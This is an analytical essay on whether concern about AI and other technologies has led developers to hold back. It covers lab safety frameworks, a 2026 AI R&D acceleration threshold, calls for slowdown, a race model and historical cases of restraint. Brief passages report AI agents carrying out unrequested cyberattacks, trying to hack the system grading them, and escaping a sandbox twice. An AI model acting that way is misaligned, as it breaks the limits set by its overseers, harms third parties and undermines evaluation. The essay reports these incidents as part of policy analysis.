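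Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their abilities. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new Claude Opus 4 had reached the policy's threshold for biological and similar weapons, so it switched on stricter safeguards, including filters that block dangerous answers, and released the model the same day. Eight days earlier, it had loosened the security standard for such models, which no longer had to be protected against theft by sophisticated insiders.

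The original version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote the framework and added that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In July 2025 it treated its new ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and, like Anthropic, released the system with extra safeguards.

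In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The new policy separates the company's own plans from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic calls the policy "a voluntary framework" and revised it again in April, May and July. Some of the changes may be improvements, since a company has good reason to change its rules as it learns more about a risk. But a 2023 forecast that Anthropic would stop at a threshold would have relied on a promise the company later withdrew.

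The frameworks may still have caused delays that outsiders cannot see. For example, a company might hold a finished model for a month until its filters are ready, then release both together.

### The threshold that Anthropic met in November 2026

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI development. The company reaches it if it observes or expects its models to improve as much in one year as they normally would in two, and if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speedup. For example, if its models had been gaining 10 points a year on some test, the threshold would be 20 points a year. A doubling that came only from hiring more researchers would not count.

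METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 times if the data include other companies' models.

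Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, that the evidence could help other developers go faster, is both a legitimate safety reason and a commercial one.

Anthropic said in its public August report that the acceleration was below a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one set of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible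 that they had already crossed the threshold. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion of an earlier risk report, from February.

Because estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, someone has to decide whether the company has reached the threshold of 2. The policy leaves that decision to Anthropic, whose own research is at stake.

Anthropic made the decision on 10 November, in an amendment to its S-1, the document a US company files before first selling shares to the public. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on its current models. In the original filing, two weeks earlier, the company had warned investors that it might notice a big acceleration only after the fact. On 2 November it added that this had already happened.

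Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of forecasts, so it acted earlier than if it had waited for test results. This counts in its favour, because test results come in only after the research that produced them. But once the threshold is met, its policy calls mainly for more supervision. Anthropic plans to record all critical development work, use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, step up its security and alignment research, and publish reports for outside review. It leaves the more demanding measures as recommendations to the whole industry and says it "cannot commit to following" them alone.

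A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, to raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the responsible development of AI against shareholders' profits, and investors cannot simply demand the fastest possible release. But meeting the threshold did not halt the sale. On 2 December the July version of the safety policy was still in force, and Anthropic was still working out what meeting the threshold implied.

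Delaying a release would have done little about this danger. The concern is that AI is speeding up research inside the company, which it can do whether or not the public has access to the model. Restraint would mean limiting how Anthropic's own researchers use the model, or training the next one more slowly. A forecaster could not detect either from release dates, which are the easiest thing to observe.

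### The calls for a slowdown

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. They mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

Amodei followed on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for and had tried to hack the system grading them. The harm was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet.

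Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a deal with authoritarian states. The only step Anthropic committed to immediately was hosting evaluators. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps its promises, but hosting them does not slow the company down. Amodei also said that his plan did not mean halting training.

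Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favourably the same day. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Days later, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) noted that slowing down would be harder than endorsing it.

Competition law was one difficulty, because rivals that agree to improve their products more slowly may be breaking it, as they would if they agreed on prices. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, ruled out an exemption for such powerful companies.

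On 18 September four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that this makes a subscription worth less. The case depends on whether the companies made an agreement, and public essays and social media replies may not amount to one. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, so any of the four could postpone a model without facing this claim. The law therefore helps explain why the companies did not act together, but it does not explain why none of them slowed down first.

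No developer is publicly known to have rescheduled a release because of the September statements. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, less than two months after Amodei's essay. AP (2026) reported that month that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's evidence ended in October, which left little time for a slowdown to appear. But Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to change if developers coordinated on pacing, which suggests that it had not yet changed them much on its own.

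OpenAI, on the other hand, announced in late September that it was pausing training again after its agents escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) for a second time, according to a Fortune headline displayed beside AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A pause of a few days to repair the sandbox would be closer to mitigation, while one of several months would be the clearest restraint of the year. Either way, OpenAI was reacting to a failure in its own systems, and general worry about AI had not led it to pause.

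By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposed a law with speed limits on self-improving AI, and reported that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following such rules voluntarily. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that each company adopt the same limits on its own. He proposed basing them on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would not train a model below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

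Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's loss figures. But he noted that loss leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could keep to the limit and still make its models much more capable. These proposals are specific enough to test, because anyone with access to the figures could see whether a company had stopped at the limit.

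### Scores for voluntary commitments

In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft, and more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 of them on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

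These scores probably understate what companies did, because a company that guards its models well but publishes nothing about it gets no credit. They also have little to do with release speed, since the companies had promised to test their models but had not promised to delay releasing them.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades companies more broadly. In the summer 2025 edition, Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. Meta and xAI each received a D. The three companies whose leaders had signed the extinction statement scored higher than the two whose leaders had not, so developers that warn of danger seem to do more safety work. None of the seven companies scored above a D for its plans to keep control of very advanced AI, the danger that the statement addressed. The institute campaigns for stricter rules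 and chose the criteria, so the companies' ranking is more informative than their letter grades.

### Why a worried developer may release anyway

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a simple mathematical model in which developers know exactly how dangerous AI is and still cut corners on safety. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its speed is *c* − *s*, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

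A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.1, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, the second team can overtake it with a level just under 0.2. It does so because winning that way is worth almost 0.2 to it, while losing is worth 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the leader chooses 0.2 instead, the second team would have to go below 0.1 to win, which is worth slightly less than the 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 it gets by losing. The leader therefore wins, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

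The leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to 1. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster would be 40%. With the original lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.1, the chance would be zero.

When teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, they all choose the same level of safety, *μ*/(*ne*), again up to a maximum of 1. Here *n* is the number of teams, *e* is the enmity between them, and *μ* is the range over which capabilities vary. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 75% with four. If the four teams halve their enmity, the chance falls to 50%.

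Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. In the model with two teams and full enmity, the average chance of disaster is 50% when the teams know nothing about capabilities and 67% when they know both teams' capabilities, because a team that sees a rival close behind is afraid to slow down. This is a drawback of the proposals to publish loss figures, which would help outsiders check that a limit is being kept but also let each company see how close its rivals are.

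The teams in the model all agree about the danger, so disagreement about it cannot explain why they take risks. We can model a team's worry by lowering the value it places on a disaster from 0 to −1. If both teams are worried, the leader in the first example can raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.4, which cuts the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%. If only the leader is worried, and the teams choose at the same time, its level stays at 0.2 because the other team would overtake it at any higher level. One developer's warning is then a poor guide to what it will do, even if the warning is sincere.

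The model has one race with one winner, whereas real companies release new AI systems every few months and can catch up after falling behind. The model also treats safety purely as a disadvantage. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that customers, courts and regulators can punish a company for unsafe products, so some caution is in its interest. They also thought that many developers would prefer to be careful if they could trust others to do the same. A credible promise from a rival could do more to encourage caution at such companies than another warning.

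### The argument for staying at the frontier

Amodei gives another reason for a worried company to keep building. In his "race to the top", a leading company introduces a good safety practice and its rivals copy it to compete. He writes that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and that those companies become much more interested in it once a few recruits have done so. A company that stopped building would lose this influence, while less careful developers carried on.

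There is some evidence that AI developers copy each other's safety commitments. OpenAI published its safety framework three months after Anthropic's, Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and that month 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own. But companies can just as easily copy a rival that weakens its commitments, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since made some of their strictest requirements depend on what their rivals do.

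Amodei admits that the argument has a drawback, because a company that leads also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is drawing others into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards more powerful AI. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even the best current practices far too weak. He also points to Amodei's concession that a company can set an example without being in first place. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep much of its influence.

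Another critic, Dave Karpf, notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic called for a slower race when it was winning and about to sell shares. A limit on every developer might preserve its lead. Amodei does write that a coordinated slowdown would spare developers from "sacrificing commercial advantage". But a company can benefit from a rule and still be right that the rule is needed, and Anthropic's interest is a better reason to doubt its promises than to doubt its evidence about the risk.

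Anthropic has much more money at stake than when it withheld Claude from release in 2022. According to Research & Development World, the company expected revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $4.8 billion in the first. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down alone, and that its business plan depends on AI that improves itself, without which the company expects to lose to its rivals. Amodei had given self-improving AI as his first reason for slowing down.

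Amodei rejects a complete stop as neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition depends on what Anthropic believes rather than on a test result, so outsiders cannot tell how close Anthropic is to meeting it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the companies could choose to stop now.

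## When has worry about a technology led to restraint?

A serious objection to using cloud computing and connected devices as precedents is that both are familiar because they spread, so both are cases in which worry failed to stop a technology. Suppose 100 new technologies alarmed people over the past century and developers dropped 30 of them for that reason. Someone who looked for precedents only among products on sale today would find none of those 30 and would conclude that worry never stops a technology.

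*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, argues that the dangerous weapons states planned but dropped are much less well remembered than those they built. Maas lists many abandoned projects, including radiological "death dust" and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* collects similar cases in which someone had a strong incentive to pursue a technology but did not.

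These lists have the opposite bias, because they include only technologies that somebody held back. Safety was also often not the reason for holding back. Maas attributes some cases to cost, political infighting or the belief that the technology would not work. So neither kind of list can show how often worry leads to restraint. The five cases below can't either, because some restraint followed the worry in each one. They can show who had the power to hold back, what they lost by doing so, and whether worry was enough without help from the law or the market.

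### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy it. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine genes from bacteria with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He also planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the *E. coli* part of the work, according to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*.

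By 1973 a new technique had made such combinations much easier. In July 1974 Berg and a small committee, backed by the US National Academy of Sciences, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have linked DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could carry it into bacteria.

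The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that work should resume with safeguards. Only four or five voted against the final statement. One was James Watson, a discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the call for a pause but now wanted to end it without such detailed restrictions.

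The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sorts experiments into four levels of risk and matches each with precautions. At the lowest level, researchers wore laboratory coats and didn't eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks and showered on the way out. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria or viruses that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The statement still ruled out a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs.

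*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may voluntarily agree to prohibit research. The pause and the short list of experiments that stayed off limits fit that description, but the meeting mostly replaced restraint with measures to reduce risk.

Pausing for seven months was a sacrifice in such a competitive field, and some Europeans suspected a trick. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes a Swiss biologist who had heard that the Americans were using the pause to keep others out while they explored their own early results.

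The safeguards lasted longer than the pause because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, adopted them. The day after the conference ended, an NIH committee made the provisional statement its interim rules. Full guidelines followed in 1976, and the NIH did not substantially relax them until the end of 1978. As Scheffler (2025) points out in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, the guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal grants.

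#### Voluntary restraint or a way to avoid regulation?

Historians disagree about why the scientists acted. Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, calls Asilomar "an inherently political event". In her view, its purpose was to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls, so the organisers had to keep military, industrial and medical uses off the agenda. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) notes that Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was absent, and questions how representative the meeting was.

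Some of the organisers' statements support Wright. According to GMWatch, which campaigns against genetic modification, David Baltimore said in 1974 that the coming meeting was a way of "avoiding governmental responses". Berg later wrote, as quoted in *Trust in Science*, that scientists had feared "crippling restrictions" if the matter became a public debate.

The order of events suggests that concern about safety and fear of outside control both played a part, at different times. When Berg postponed his own experiment in 1971, only biologists were involved in the argument, so he probably did it because he thought the critics might be right. By the conference, fear of outside control was plain. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained that researchers could be liable for harm, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over their work. Fredrickson writes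 that this made the scientists more determined to agree on something the next morning. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, told Michigan Public (2025) that the panel had warned the researchers to take the lead or less well-informed people would step in.

If the scientists restricted themselves to keep the government out, they succeeded only in part. Years of hearings, draft laws and lawsuits followed, and Fredrickson, who became head of the NIH a few months after Asilomar, thought the scientists had endangered their own freedom by restricting themselves. Congress never passed a law on the technique, and *Pathogen Security* credits the scientists' early action for this. But in 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, halted all recombinant DNA work for three months and set up a citizens' board, which recommended stricter precautions than the NIH's. By 2024, 90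 communities around Boston had their own rules. Scheffler argues that these rules helped the biotechnology industry grow, because investors and companies knew what local authorities would allow.

In 2008 Berg wrote that nobody had reported a public health hazard from recombinant DNA since Asilomar. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes this passage to support early regulation, but the lack of reported hazards could equally mean that the safeguards worked or that the technique was never dangerous.

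### Modified crops in Europe

The restraint on genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe has lasted much longer. In the late 1990s many European consumers and environmental groups distrusted the crops, soon after mad cow disease had damaged their trust in official assurances about food. British supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block new approvals. The EU approved no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004.

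Planting hardly recovered after approvals resumed. In 2019 EU farmers planted about 112,000 hectares of GM maize, nearly all of it in Spain. That was less than 0.1% of the roughly 190 million hectares of GM crops worldwide. Since 2015 EU countries have been able to ban the cultivation of a GM crop without proving that it is dangerous, and 17 of them, along with four regions in other countries, soon did so.

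Law caused much of the restraint on genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe, but lost demand also contributed. The chemical company BASF spent more than a decade getting a GM potato approved for industrial starch. It stopped selling the potato in 2012, two years after approval, and moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States because too few European consumers, farmers and politicians accepted the technology.

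Europe gave up less than one would conclude from the planting figures. It imports around 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, most of them genetically modified, to feed its animals. Shops don't have to label the resulting meat and milk as GM. Europe can easily grow ordinary maize, but it can't grow nearly enough protein feed and would have struggled to replace the imports it kept.

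Americans were worried too. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 49% of US adults said GM foods were worse for health than other foods. That year, GM varieties covered 94% of the country's soybean fields. American regulators had approved the crops in the 1990s, before most people had heard of them, and there was no national label identifying them to shoppers. A forecaster who knew only how many people were worried could not have predicted such different outcomes.

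European restraint may now be loosening. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on lighter rules for many gene-edited plants, though not for plants with genes from unrelated species.

### Nuclear power after accidents

Accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and Fukushima in Japan in 2011 made people more afraid of nuclear power. In the United States, power companies eventually cancelled about half of the roughly 250 reactors they had ordered. No reactor ordered after 1978 was finished until the two at Vogtle in Georgia, which started operating in 2023 and 2024.

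American orders for nuclear reactors collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Power companies ordered around 40 reactors in 1973, but only 13 in total from 1975 to 1978. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, and interest rates and construction costs were rising.

Worry may still have contributed to reactor cancellations by raising construction costs. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes a tenfold rise in American construction costs to safety oversight, and traces much of that oversight to public opposition. With fewer plants under construction, the industry had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. If this is right, a company that cancelled a reactor purely to save money was responding indirectly to other people's fears. But it is difficult to separate the effect of safety rules from the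 effects of poor management and changing designs, and a factor of ten is at the high end of what anyone would attribute to regulation alone.

In other countries governments made the decision openly:

| Country | Before the accident | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, after Chernobyl | Three working reactors | Referendum in 1987, last reactor shut by 1990 |
| Germany, after Fukushima | 17 reactors | Eight shut in 2011, the last three in April 2023 |
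| Japan, after Fukushima | 54 reactors | All offline by May 2012, 14 restarted by the end of 2025 |

Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement long before the Fukushima accident and had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010 and reversed itself a few months later, after the accident. The reversal therefore largely restored an existing plan. The state later agreed to pay the power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation.

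Public worry elsewhere had less effect. France kept building reactors after Chernobyl and still gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. China stopped approving new plants for over a year after Fukushima, but then resumed and now has more reactors under construction than any other country. Even Italy's restraint may end, since its cabinet approved a bill in 2025 to allow nuclear power again.

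### Selling facial recognition to police

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three American technology companies restricted their facial recognition business within four days of each other. IBM said it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon stopped police from using its product, Rekognition, for a year. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law regulating it.

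Researchers and civil rights groups had been warning about facial recognition for years. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The worst misclassified 35% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 1% of lighter-skinned men. This evidence alone was not enough to change Amazon's position, and the company defended police use of Rekognition against such criticism until the protests.

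The companies gave up very little money. Microsoft said it had not been selling facial recognition to American police. *The Washington Post* reported in 2019 that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of Amazon's best-known police customers, was paying about $7 a month for its searches. The possible damage to the companies' reputations and their relations with staff was much larger.

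Amazon extended its one-year pause indefinitely in May 2021, so the pause has lasted longer than the voluntary one on recombinant DNA. But police continued to use facial recognition from other companies. Clearview AI, a small company that collects photographs from the internet, said that about 2,400 American police agencies were using its product in 2020 and more than 3,100 a year later. IBM's restraint was also narrower than it had sounded. In 2023 it signed a contract worth about £55 million to work on a British government biometrics system that would include facial recognition for police. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 promise because the system was not general-purpose and would not be used for mass surveillance.

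### Editing human embryos

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on. Scientists and ethicists objected to it long before it was practical. *Governing with public engagement* traces the distinction between changing a patient's own body cells and changing inherited DNA to a US presidential commission's report of 1982. After the gene-editing tool CRISPR made such changes much easier, an international summit concluded in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to proceed until the technique was safe and there was broad agreement in society.

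In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third edited child was born later. Chinese guidelines already forbade this, and in 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Nobody else is known to have produced an edited child since.

Of the five cases, heritable genome editing comes closest to complete restraint, and that restraint has strong legal support. A 2020 survey of policies in 106 countries by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 prohibited heritable editing, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed it. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the drug regulator from considering applications for it. Few parents have much reason to want the technique yet, because clinics can usually test embryos for a known genetic disease and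 implant an unaffected one.

Supporters of a pause on heritable gene editing appealed to Asilomar, and some of the same scientists took part in both. Many of Asilomar's leaders met again 25 years later and agreed that it had succeeded only because the organisers had limited the discussion to safety, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). Better containment can address a worry about escaped bacteria, but not the objection that parents should not choose their descendants' genes at all, which may be why the restraint on heritable editing has lasted so much longer.

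Restraint on heritable genome editing is still under pressure. In 2025 an American company, Preventive, announced almost $30 million in funding for research on the technique. In November 2026 participants in a national dialogue in South Africa discussed whether and when to allow it, according to the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), which campaigns against heritable editing.

### Five conditions that seem to matter

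The cases differ on five conditions that could make restraint easier or harder.

| Case | Who could proceed | Is a breach visible? | Loss from waiting | Substitute | Rule or liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small but growing field | Usually, once published | Months of research | None | None at first, then funding rules |
| GM crops in the EU | Few seed companies, many farmers | Yes | Large for seed companies | Ordinary seed | EU and national law |
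| Nuclear power in Germany | Four power companies | Yes | Billions of euros | Coal, gas, wind and solar | National law |
| Facial recognition for US police | Many suppliers | Often not | Small | Rival suppliers | Some local bans |
| Heritable genome editing | Many laboratories and clinics | Only if someone talks | Small so far | Embryo testing | Law in most countries studied |

Restraint should be easier when only a few organisations have to agree. The German government had to deal with only four companies. When IBM, Amazon and Microsoft withdrew, the police still had other suppliers. Heritable editing does not fit this pattern, because thousands of laboratories can use CRISPR and restraint has still held, with one known exception. The threat of prison and of losing a career may have deterred the many people who could proceed.

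Whether a single exception to restraint is tolerable depends on the field. AI Impacts notes that the danger from past technologies mostly grew with the amount people built, so halving the number of nuclear plants roughly halved the risk. If a single breach could cause worldwide harm, matching the record of restraint on heritable editing would not be enough.

Restraint seems to depend partly on whether a breach would be visible. Nobody can build a nuclear power station in secret, and inspectors can test a field of maize for genetic modification. Experiments in a closed laboratory are much harder to detect, yet most scientists seem to have respected the 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA research. This is partly because biologists get credit for an experiment only by publishing it, which would have revealed the breach. Biologists were less reliable when publication wasn't at stake. In the early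 1970s the NIH asked researchers who received certain hybrid viruses to sign an agreement about precautions, and Fredrickson notes that a number of them did not keep to it.

States can also gain from work they never publish. Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was building up a secret biological weapons programme, which later used genetic engineering. The programme violated a treaty the government had signed, which had no inspection system.

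Visibility alone does not stop a breach, though. In Brazil a court blocked GM soybeans in 1998, but farmers in the south openly planted smuggled Argentine seed on a huge scale. The government gave in and legalised their harvest in 2003.

Restraint depends on how much the people deciding stand to lose. The companies lost little by limiting facial recognition, just as AI developers' longest delays came before many rivals had similar products. Maas also thinks restraint was easier when a technology had a long and uncertain path to any payoff, with nothing to sell along the way. Germany and Japan shut down working nuclear plants worth billions, but ministers made that choice, not the power companies, and they could pass much of the cost on to taxpayers and customers.

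In another example from AI Impacts, deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought forward the covid vaccines by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but the first such trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Regulators are blamed when something they approved goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well, so they lose little by waiting. Vaccine companies may not have lost much either, because they could expect to sell their doses anyway. AI Impacts considers this uncertainty about who would have profited the main reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting strong temptation.

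**Restraint may be easier when the technology has a substitute.** European farmers could plant ordinary maize instead of GM maize, Germany could replace nuclear power with more coal and wind, and parents could have their embryos tested instead of edited. Europe had no substitute for imported GM soy and kept buying it. The pause on recombinant DNA fits less well, since nothing else could do the same job, but it was also by far the shortest of the five. A substitute does not produce restraint by itself, since American farmers had all the ordinary seed they wanted and still switched to GM seed.

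**Restraint has depended partly on whether a rule or liability backed the worry.** The restraint that required the largest sacrifices, on nuclear power and GM crops, was based on law. The scientists at Asilomar were more willing to agree after hearing about lawsuits. But a rule can fail if people can evade it, as the Brazilian farmers did. A rule may also move the activity elsewhere. "Three-person IVF", which uses DNA from a second woman to avoid certain inherited diseases, is prohibited in the United States, but clinics in countries without rules now routinely offer it to foreigners, according to a STAT investigation that the Center for Genetics and Society summarises.

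Some restraint has also lasted without any law. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might reduce the damage from global warming by trillions of dollars a year, and cost a thousandth as much. For decades, disapproval among climate scientists, and later pressure from activists, prevented most research on it. But this taboo depended on a small community, and one respected scientist could weaken it. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it, the number of papers on geoengineering grew more than twentyfold within two years.

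## How should a forecaster use stated concern about AI agents?

Most forecasts about AI agents deal with questions like how many firms will use them next year, not whether worry will stop the technology altogether. To forecast adoption, a forecaster should first extend the recent trend in use and only then consider whether concern is a reason to change the result.

### Turning a gap in adoption into a delay

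Adoption of a new technology often follows an S-shaped logistic curve. Growth is slow at first, speeds up, and slows again when few potential users are left. Percentage points are therefore a poor measure of pace, because the same technology may gain three points in one year and twenty in another.

A better measure is the odds of adoption, which are the share of firms that have adopted divided by the share that have not. Adoption of 50% means odds of 1, and 70% means odds of 2.33. On a logistic curve, the odds grow by the same factor every year. If that factor is 2.33, adoption goes from 50% to 70% in one year, then to 84% and 93% in the next two. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, rises by the same amount each year, so its graph is a straight line.

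If worried and unworried firms follow parallel lines, the time between them is the delay:

delay in years = (log-odds of adoption among unworried firms − log-odds among worried firms) ÷ yearly growth in log-odds

In the hypothetical survey of 1,000 firms, 50% of the unworried firms and 40% of the worried ones had adopted AI agents, and adoption among the unworried rose to 70% in a year. The log-odds are −0.405 at 40%, 0 at 50% and 0.847 at 70%, so the gap between the groups is 0.405 and the unworried firms' yearly growth is 0.847. Dividing 0.405 by 0.847 gives 0.48, so the gap equals about half a year of growth.

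That delay applies only to worried firms. Total adoption was 44%, and would have been 50% if worry had not delayed any firms. By the same formula, the whole market is about three and a half months behind.

All of this assumes that worry caused the gap. If half of the gap in log-odds came from something else, such as the worried firms' line of business, their delay would be three months. If firms stopped worrying because they had adopted agents, as people did after getting the Lyme vaccine, there might be no delay.

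The formula also assumes that all the worried firms will eventually adopt. If a fifth of them never will, then 40% adoption is half of those that ever will, so the eventual adopters are as far along as the unworried firms at 50%. Worry would then have permanently deterred a fifth of the worried firms without delaying the rest. A second survey could help distinguish delay from permanent refusal. When 70% of the unworried firms have adopted, about 61% of the worried firms should have adopted if they are merely late, but 56% if a fifth will never adopt.

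A constant delay also produces different gaps in adoption at different times. If worried firms adopted half a year later than unworried firms, they would be three percentage points behind when 10% of unworried firms had adopted, ten points behind at 50%, and four points behind at 90%. A gap that narrows as a technology becomes common therefore doesn't show that people have stopped worrying.

### Adjusting the trend only for what has changed

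An adoption trend already reflects the concern people had while it formed. A forecaster who extends the trend and then delays the forecast by half a year because most firms are worried counts that worry twice. Only a change in concern, or in what concerned people can do about it, justifies an adjustment.

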